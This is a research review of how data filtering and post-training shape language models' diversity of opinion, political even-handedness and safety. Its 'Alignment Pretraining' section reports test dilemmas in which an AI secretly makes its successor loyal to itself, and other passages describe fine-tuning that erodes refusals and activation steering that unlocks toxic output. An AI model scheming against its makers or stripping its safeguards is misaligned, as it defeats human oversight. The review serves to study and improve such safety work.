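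A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it always answers no but writes a superb defence of the opposite view on request, it makes the best case well but doesn't match the population. A model that answers yes five times in a hundred, but can only add that the world is crowded, matches the population and argues the view poorly. One that writes the same excellent essay 50 times has no variety, though this doesn't matter to a student who needs only one essay.

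### Opinions before and after human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested how well models match public opinion. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. They compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65. For each question, they read off the probability the model gave to each answer instead of asking the question many times.

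Their score for the match between two spreads of opinion is the average over all questions of

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers, not counting refusals. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one spread into the other, counting how much probability moves and how many steps it moves along the scale of answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

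Suppose that 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always gives the first answer has a W of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so its alignment is 0.67. A model that picks at random among the four answers has a W of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83. A model can therefore score higher by answering at random, which takes no understanding of the question, than by always giving the most common answer.

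The table shows the alignment of five of the models with three political groups.

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI, base) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, human feedback) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, human feedback) | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.782 |

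OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, matched all three groups worse than the base model davinci did, and the drop was largest for the very conservative. It usually gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden about 99% of the time. AI21's model changed much less after human feedback, so the concentration on one answer seems to depend on how a company does this training. The companies published incomplete descriptions of their models, so the base and trained versions may differ in other ways.

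The team then tried to steer the models on 500 contentious questions by telling them to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people. Most models moved somewhat closer to the assigned group's views, but they still matched some groups better than others. The exception was ada, which had the highest alignment in the table and didn't improve with steering. It may have scored well mainly because it spread its probability widely across the answers.

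A more basic weakness is that the measure barely penalizes a model for leaving out contrarian views. On the question about having children, a model that always answers no has a W of 0.05 and an alignment of 0.95, even though it never gives the minority's answer. The models tested are also several generations old, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether answers to multiple-choice questions predict what a model writes in conversation.

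### Better answers to unfamiliar requests, with less variety

Developers usually apply human feedback through a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which only trains a model on sample answers. Both versions started from Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA base model.

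In one task, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then had to summarise newspaper articles. In the other, they learned to follow instructions and were then given harder ones, including requests with several steps that built on each other. GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers. The RLHF model did better than the supervised one on both familiar and unfamiliar material, and much better on the many-step instructions. This is evidence against the idea that post-training on people's preferences makes a model unable to handle anything new. But the unfamiliar material consisted of a new genre and more complicated requests, not unfamiliar opinions.

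To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the other model's. The two models were about equal on a third measure, which counts how often the outputs contradict or imply each other. This measure would be the most relevant to opposing viewpoints, but two good summaries of the same post shouldn't contradict each other, so the task left little room for a difference.

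The loss of variety also appeared only in summaries. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, and suspect that their measures suit only short texts.

They also tried to recover the lost variety by adjusting the training. The quantity that RLHF maximises is roughly

reward = score from the reward model − β × distance from the supervised model

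so a larger β should hold the model closer to its more varied starting point. When the team raised β, the answers got worse, as expected, but they also became less varied. The trade-off is evidently not a simple matter of turning one dial. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the prediction of single tokens from variety in finished answers, and reports that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the two.

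### Do different assistants give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different assistants answer alike. If so, a user who finds one assistant predictable would gain little by trying another. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, chose 100, and had more than 70 models answer each 50 times. They used a separate program to turn every answer into a list of numbers, then measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their lists.

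In 79% of pairs of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth. Jiang and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is shared training data, training on other models' output or something else.

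The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request have to be. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but these mostly answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score often reflects the shared subject and format. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

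The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, in which the models had to write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer's team gave nearly the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. They summarised the results as an effective number of comparisons:

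effective number = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of comparison i. Two equally common comparisons give an effective number of 2. If one comparison has a share of 90% and ten others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.7, even though there are 11 comparisons in all.

The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. The effective number was 6.2, and the remaining answers contained many rare metaphors rather than a second large group. Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the shape of the distribution, but the answers in their data are still very similar. About one answer in six listed several metaphors, and these lists supplied most of the rare ones. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the river appeared in 85% and the effective number was 1.9. In one set of Jiang's data, the river appeared in 90% of answers.

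Metaphors about time were also among the least varied for the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither team asked people to write metaphors for comparison, and many people would probably compare time to a river too.

If arguments behave like metaphors, an assistant that has learned an unpopular argument may include it in a list of considerations but almost never build an essay around it unless the user asks. That would be a limit on what the assistant produces without being asked, and a better request can fix it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A method of picking less likely words, which Jiang's team had tried, made little difference. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* recommends changes to training as one part of a broader solution, which is more cautious than the conclusion Schaeffer and colleagues quote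 from it.

Jiang's team also collected 25 human ratings for each answer in a large set. Reward models and automated judges matched these ratings less well for answers on which people's tastes differed, even when the overall quality was comparable. Reward models guide post-training, and one that scores answers as if everyone had the same taste will push the assistant towards a single kind of answer. This may be one way that post-training narrows the range of an assistant's answers.

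### Post-training that keeps a wider range

A user with an unusual outlook wants a model to pick up that outlook from a few examples. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this in-context steerability, and distinguish it from using examples to show a model which task to do. Examples of addition, for instance, only prompt the model to use an ability it already has. But to predict how a particular stranger will answer a survey, the model has to set aside its usual answer and work from what the stranger has said so far.

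The team assembled more than 90 tasks of this second kind from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys and people's ratings of chatbots. They tested the base and assistant versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In 76 comparisons of accuracy, the assistant did significantly worse than its base model in 35 and better in 7. On tests of general ability, it did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The usual post-training kept or improved the models' general ability but made them less able to adopt someone else's pattern of answers.

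Spectrum Tuning is an alternative form of post-training. It gives a base model a task description and a series of examples, such as one person's survey answers, in random order, and trains it to predict each answer from the ones before. Because many people fit the same description, the model does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers, then narrowing that spread as examples accumulate.

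The table shows how well each version predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, which covers moral and political attitudes, given up to 21 of the person's earlier answers. Spectrum Tuning did not use the survey as a source.

| Model | Base: % correct | Assistant: % correct | Spectrum: % correct | Base: loss | Assistant: loss | Spectrum: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (12 billion parameters) | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
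| Qwen (14 billion) | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the loss of two of the assistants more than doubled. Gemma's base model gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22% (e^−1.50) on a geometric average, while its assistant version gave it less than 2% (e^−4.10). When the assistant was wrong, it had given the person's actual answer almost no probability. This matters most for people with unusual opinions. Llama's assistant was much less overconfident, which again suggests that the damage depends on the company's methods.

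Across all the held-out multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. On free text, such as people's written opinions, it mostly matched the base model. The experiment shows that post-training need not reduce a model's variety, but because Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model, it doesn't show that developers can restore variety to a finished assistant. Sorensen and colleagues also didn't ask people with unpopular views to judge whole essays.

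They suggest that ordinary post-training may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or may reward models too often for finding one correct answer, but they didn't test these explanations. The comparison between base model and assistant shows that pretraining filters can't be the whole cause. It doesn't show how much the filters contribute, because none of the four teams (Sorensen's, Santurkar's, Kirk's and Jiang's) varied them.

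### The companies' own political tests

Two developers have published tests that deal more directly with argument, each using its own model as the main judge. Anthropic states in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that Claude should be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. This is the standard for making the best case for a position, except that Anthropic applies it only to "most viewpoints".

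The test measures how evenly a model treats opposing political sides, which is slightly different from whether it can argue for positions that most people reject. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the two requests in a pair come from opposite political sides. For example, one might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, helpfulness and strength of evidence.

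Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude's own grading didn't put a Claude model first, which makes crude favouritism unlikely. But Claude had an advantage, because Anthropic had recently added its rules on political balance to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

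As a check, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. If each grader passed about nine pairs in ten, they would agree about 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be roughly 0.56, which is decent agreement but weaker than it first appears.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer merely observed that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. In others, one side's essay was clearly more persuasive. People with unpopular views complain about such bland non-answers, so the choice of grader can determine whether the test detects the problem.

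Even a strict grader would only compare the two essays with each other, so two equally modest essays could pass without either making the best case for its side. Most of the positions also have tens of millions of American supporters. A model could be well trained to argue for both lower and higher taxes and still be unable to defend the miasma theory or the view that it is wrong to have children.

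Anthropic also found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing side in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusals were rare, at 5% and 3%. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7 did, and lists this as an improvement. That is true for a user who asks what to think about immigration, but frequent concessions may make an essay worse for a user who asks for the strongest case against it. In the same card, Anthropic also reports a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals.

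OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. For motherhood, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, and the angry conservative one is why so many young women are "brainwashed" into thinking of children as a curse. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

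The GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower than those of the older models, GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions were close to OpenAI's standard. Angry questions produced moderate bias, and angry liberal questions produced more of it than angry conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are political. If one response in a thousand answered a slanted political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of those answers.

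The Decoder points out that the test reflects OpenAI's internal definitions and mainly American English usage. Under those definitions, one-sided coverage is a fault only if the user hasn't asked for one side. The test therefore mostly covers users who hold a view and ask a question, and it hardly measures how well an assistant makes the best case for a position on request. An assistant that answered every question with a neutral survey of opinion would probably score very well.

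Politics also influences what counts as bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that a US executive order requires companies that sell to the government to provide politically neutral chatbots, but defines bias partly by the government's own position on contentious issues such as diversity programmes. An academic study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors relied on users' judgments instead of the companies' definitions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, it found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Here too, instructions changed the models' behaviour without changing their training text. But an answer that users see as neutral needn't contain a good argument for an unpopular position.

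Researchers could directly test whether a model can make the best case for a view by mixing its essays with essays by people who hold that view, then asking other believers to tell them apart. Judges who couldn't tell would be right about half the time. They should also rate each essay's strength, because ordinary believers often argue badly, and a model that imitated them perfectly would pass as a believer while making a weak case.

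### Why developers limit one-sided argument

Some reluctance to argue is deliberate. The character traits that Anthropic has trained into its models since early 2024 include a commitment not to produce rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. The company's reason is that people should make high-stakes political choices freely. It describes this training as experimental and regularly revises the traits. If a test asks a model with this trait for a persuasive essay, the model might well write a more guarded one than it could.

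The worry behind such limits is reasonable. Someone who asks for a defence of the miasma theory knows it is an exercise, but people who find the essay on a website may not. An essay claiming that contaminated water is harmless could make readers ill. A model can write thousands of versions of it, and the risk grows as models become more persuasive.

Limits also have drawbacks. An assistant in 1850 that declined to argue against the medical consensus would have refused to help John Snow. Historians, lawyers and students also need good statements of views they don't hold. One compromise is to write the essay at full strength and put any corrections in a separate note before or after it. Anthropic's count of opposing perspectives apparently doesn't distinguish such a note from an essay full of concessions.

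Agreeing with a contrarian is also different from arguing his case well. OpenAI treats amplifying a user's political stance as a form of bias, and found it to be one of the three most common forms in its results. If an assistant told every user with an unpopular theory that he was right, its agreement would be worthless, since a user with the opposite theory would hear the same thing.

Paired requests could detect this fault. A tester would claim to believe a theory in one conversation and its opposite in another, and ask the assistant each time whether the theory is true. In two more conversations, the tester would ask for the best case for each side. A good assistant would write two strong and different essays, but assess the evidence the same way whichever theory the tester claimed to believe.

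## What does filtering gain in safety, and can the gain be had at less cost?

Developers accept the losses described so far because they expect filtering to make the model safer. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried more than halved the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation. Anthropic has tested the filtering of dangerous knowledge on its own models. Several other teams have looked for a similar benefit while deleting less, by labeling the bad text, rewriting it, training the model against parts of it, or adding good text beside it.

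### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove text that would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They compared six ways to score documents. The one that took the least compute searched for words from a list of dangerous names, and those that took the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example to judge each document against written rules.

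The team had no labelled documents for the comparison, so it had Claude write them. The harmless documents were Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues also used. Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it costs too much to run on a whole pretraining corpus. A far smaller model that the team trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

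They then pretrained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. With the small classifier and a threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, because blind guessing scores 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If a model picks at random among the four options whenever it can't answer a question, these scores mean that the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. The margin of error is 0.4 points on each score, so the fall is probably real. But the unfiltered model also did poorly, so the result is little guide to how much a filter would lower a far stronger model's score. Chen and colleagues also seem to have picked the threshold after seeing the results, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

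The filter caused no significant drop on any of the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and school and university questions in chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. When the team made the filter too aggressive, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how far a developer can target harmful information when the knowledge is dual-use and honest users rely on the same science.

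Their experiment also shows that a classifier can do well on a test set but still filter badly. When they had Sonnet give a second opinion on the documents the small classifier flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote.

O'Brien's team found that the missing knowledge was hard for an attacker to restore with further training, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

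### What companies disclose about released models

Developers publish much less about how they filter training data for the models they release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company used its moderation tool and other safety classifiers to filter out child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN text.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose parameters anyone can download. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions only that OpenAI filtered out "certain harmful data" on CBRN subjects during pretraining. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Cutting the datasets was less selective than filtering for harm, since it presumably removed a good deal of harmless biology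 too.

OpenAI did not treat the filter as sufficient protection. It also simulated a well-funded attacker by training the larger model to browse the web and giving it extra material from biology experts. A model that can browse may find facts that the filter removed.

Of these disclosures, Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is the most relevant to contrarian views. It describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for Gemma 3, another downloadable model. The same passage lists outputs that Google wants to prevent, including "Medical advice that runs contrary to scientific or medical consensus". Google does not say that the pretraining filter covered every item on the list. If it did cover this one, it could remove correct views that most experts reject, just as a filter on medical misinformation in 1850 would have removed John Snow's work on cholera.

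Apart from the halved biology datasets, these statements give no amounts, such as what share of the text the filters removed or how often they removed harmless pages. Anthropic's post gives the fullest measurements, but it describes an experiment and doesn't say which released Claude models, if any, were trained with the filter.

### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called conditional training, which keeps the bad text in the training data but labels it. A classifier scores every sentence, and software puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model then trains on all the text in the usual way, markers included.

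Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Anyone who voted for this is a moron." The classifier rates it as toxic, so the software puts the bad marker in front of it. After many such pages, the model might learn that in sentences that begin this way the next word after "is a" is "moron" 20% of the time if the sentence carries the bad marker, and 0.1% of the time if it carries the good one. A model trained on unmarked pages can only learn the average. If 5% of these sentences are bad, it gives "moron" a probability of

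0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

When the developer later starts each sentence with the good marker, the probability falls to 0.1%, less than a tenth of what it would have been. The model has still learned the insult and where people use it.

The model may even be able to recognise insults this way. Bad sentences account for 1 percentage point of the 1.1% above, so a sentence containing "moron" is bad with a probability of about 91% (1 / 1.095). A developer could in principle use the model as a detector by comparing how well each marker predicts a comment, though Korbak and colleagues did not try this.

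The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity of 4,096 sample texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The conditionally trained model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering out the worst documents greatly reduced toxicity too, but the filtered model was less accurate on that test. In two other tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy code, filtering moved the model's general output furthest from that of GPT-3, which the researchers used as a rough sign of lost ability.

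Models that saw the markers only in the last half or last tenth of training remained more toxic than the one that saw them from the start.

The results come from a very small model, although Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 team later got good results by marking only a fraction of its pretraining text. An automated attacker that searched for provocative prompts kept making the labelled model more toxic over ten rounds, without levelling off, but the labelled model stayed far less toxic than the ordinary model under the same attack. For weapons knowledge, the method is a poor substitute for filtering because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the model still acquires the harmful knowledge and a well-crafted prompt may draw it out. Anyone who downloads such a model can also use the bad marker.

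### Rewriting the text

Maini and colleagues thought a model should be trained on harmful subjects in a suitable context. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and had a language model rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, conversations and other formats. They turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then into short moral lessons. Finally, they scattered a warning tag through the remaining unsafe text. While the trained model writes, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

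The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on these mixtures, then gave them similar post-training, including training to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, nearly all the models refused such requests. Differences appeared only after the team trained them a little further on school arithmetic, which is harmless but tends to erode refusals. The table shows how often each model then complied with a harmful request and, where the paper lists it, the model's average score on nine standard tests.

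| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| … plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| … plus refusals | 25.1% | |
| … plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| … plus warning tags and the search procedure | about 8% | |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its lack of exposure to unsafe text. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that the filter also removed many harmless pages. To avoid missing anything harmful, they gave each page the higher of two classifiers' scores. One of the models they tried as a classifier rated an article about robotic sunglasses as a 4, citing self-harm and radiation. They rejected that model, but even the combination they chose tends to rate safe pages as unsafe. The rise is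 also only five points, apparently from one training run of each kind. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is much more convincing, and it came with almost no loss on the standard tests.

Filtering mainly protects against accidents. When O'Brien and colleagues deliberately retrained one of Maini's safer assistants to comply with harmful requests, it resisted only slightly longer than an ordinary one. Maini's paper is inconsistent on whether the models refuse too much. Its introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports none on 300 harmless requests that look harmful.

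The best time to start may also depend on the method. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) continues this work and finds that with ordinary text generation, models were often most robust when safety material was added after about 20% of pretraining. With the search procedure, starting from the beginning worked best. Rathi and Radford found that delay badly weakened their filter on medical text. This makes sense because a filter has to prevent learning, while safety material can build on what the model has already learned.

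Rewriting a text keeps its subject but can lose its details and original voice. In one of the paper's examples, a caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent gently explains racism to a child. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print omits the city and the year. For contrarian views, the voice matters more than the details. If a rewriting program turned a pamphlet on miasma into a lesson about why people once believed in it, the model would learn about the theory from a teacher who rejects it.

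*Detoxification for LLM*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, tries to stay closer to the original. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrites each toxic text one token at a time. A second, smaller Qwen model, which the team has trained on hate speech, runs alongside it. Where the second model likes a token much better than the first does, the program lowers that token's chances. It produces several versions this way and keeps the one with the highest score:

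score = λ · (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) · similarity to the original

The main results use λ = 0.5. A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.80 then scores 0.85, while a more faithful version with a toxicity of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.825.

The researchers then trained existing models further on the rewritten hate speech. For GPT2-XL, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18. (The abstract gives the starting point as 0.42, but the paper's results show that 0.42 is a competing method's score.) Three models of about seven billion parameters improved at least as much. But the models' prose became duller, with GPT2-XL's output containing about half as many distinct pairs of words. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and scores on MMLU fell by one to four points.

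*Detoxification for LLM* recommends the rewritten text for pretraining, but all its models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would fail to learn if it never saw the originals. The researchers also warn that the rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric. A model meant to argue a case needs all of these.

### Training against chosen tokens

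A developer can also leave the toxic text in place and train the model not to produce it. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) first estimates which training tokens make a model toxic. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example counted for slightly more. A token gets a high score if giving it more weight would make toxic continuations more likely without doing the same for harmless ones.

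Deleting the most influential documents worked badly. Removing up to a tenth of the training examples lowered toxicity by no more than 10%, and removing half lowered it by only a third while making the prose noticeably worse. The team therefore kept the text but reversed the training signal for about 2% of the tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(chosen tokens)

For the chosen tokens, training reverses the usual sign of the loss. If the model gives an insult a probability of 0.2, that token adds ln 0.2 ≈ −1.6 to the loss. Lowering the probability to 0.01 changes this to −4.6, which reduces the loss by 3, so the model learns to avoid producing the insult. The insult still serves as context for predicting the words that follow.

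The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model that the team trained from scratch. As before, a prompt counts as toxic if at least one of its 25 continuations is toxic.

| Training | Toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text | Correct last words (LAMBADA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Banned-word filter | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
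| IF-GUIDE | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but it also damaged the model's general language ability more. Part of the toxicity gain depends on the classifier, because the team used the same one to choose its toxic examples and to rate the results. IF-GUIDE still had the lowest toxicity score, but by a smaller margin, when the results were rated by a different classifier designed to catch subtler hostility. Ordinary training scored 56%, the toxicity filter 41% and IF-GUIDE 23%.

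The method raised perplexity less when Coalson and colleagues applied it to models that had already been trained. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, toxicity fell by about as much as it had when they used the method during pretraining, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%. The damage might also be smaller in realistic pretraining, because they had trained the smaller models on only a billion tokens, about a twentieth of the ideal amount for the largest of them.

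They conclude that their models don't contain representations of toxicity at all, but one of their tests makes this doubtful. They found a direction inside the one-billion-parameter model that separates toxic from harmless prompts. Pushing the model's activity backwards along that direction made practically every prompt produce toxic text, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about toxicity and how to suppress it. A polite model may therefore still be able to recognise abuse, though they did not test this. However, if a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone could use the same method to make it produce toxic text.

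### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer might filter out papers on how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its makers, in case a model learns to behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, compared this kind of filtering with adding text about AI systems that behave well. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each.

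For one model, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept everything and added artificial news stories, research papers and fiction, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems in these added documents misbehaved in one model's data and behaved well in the other's, often after considering the bad option and rejecting it.

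To measure the effect, the team wrote 4,174 questions with Claude's help. Each describes a dilemma, such as whether an AI system should secretly make its successor loyal to itself, and offers a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. The added documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Covered situations | Other situations |
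|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which seems to conflict with Maini's finding that filtering alone made a model less safe. It is also evidence against O'Brien's suspicion that filters can't do much about propensities. But adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The first column partly reflects teaching to the test, since the team generated about 2,800 documents for each of its questions. The second column is better evidence because it shows that the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

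The advantage also remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered assistant chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. A developer can get most of this benefit without starting again, by adding the documents in the last 1% of base-model training. This gave nearly as good a result after post-training (15.2%, against 13.2% with the documents throughout).

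Adding text reduced ability more than filtering did. The average over seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered assistant, 48% for the filtered one and between 45% and 47% for those with good examples. Most of the loss was in a few tests, such as everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were present throughout. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they don't know how much of this is due to chance.

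A model that picks the right answer from two options may still behave badly when it has real tools and a long task, and these models are too weak to be tested on that. The added text also did nothing to prevent the known problem of a model learning one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehaving generally.

Adding text has an advantage for contrarian views because nothing has to be removed, so a model can still learn from what dissenters wrote. But the same method could also promote an opinion. Waight and colleagues moved a model towards the Chinese government's position with a few thousand scripted articles, and a developer who adds text to improve a model's attitudes is doing much the same thing for a better purpose.

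### One filter, two uses

Two hypothetical developers start from the same web pages and are considering the strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tested. The first sells a model that labels forum comments "hateful" or "acceptable". The second plans to publish a general model for anyone to download.

The moderation model outputs only two labels, so a filter that makes its prose politer has no benefit. Filtering can still make the model less accurate, because the filtered model in Longpre's tests did worst on examples written to fool a classifier, which is the kind of comment users write to get past a moderator. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 comments a day, 2,000 of them hateful, and filtering lowers the share of hateful comments the model catches from 90% to 85%. Another 100 hateful comments then stay up every day. Training on labelled comments afterwards would help, but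 it didn't close the gap in Longpre's experiments. This developer should leave the toxic text in, and Li and colleagues' results with 4chan posts also support this choice. Conditional training might suit the model too, if the markers work as a detector.

The moderation company would, however, lose little by filtering out weapons text, because it doesn't need that knowledge.

The second developer has more to gain from the toxicity filter, because users will read whatever the model writes. It also has fewer alternatives. A company that runs its model on its own servers can screen the output, steer the model or insist on the good marker, but anyone who downloads a model can drop all of these. Teaching the model what the filter removed is harder. This argument for filtering is strongest for weapons, where one successful misuse could do enormous damage, and weaker for insults, which anyone can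 write without help.

The filter's threshold matters a good deal. In Longpre's results for C4, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation by about 12 points and reduced toxicity identification by 1.8%. Tightening it to 0.3 lowered that share by another 10 points but reduced identification by a further 3.4%, about twice the loss for each point gained. The stricter filter also removed more pages, and a filter like this tends to remove too much text by and about minorities, which speakers of the affected dialects can't make up for by writing better prompts.

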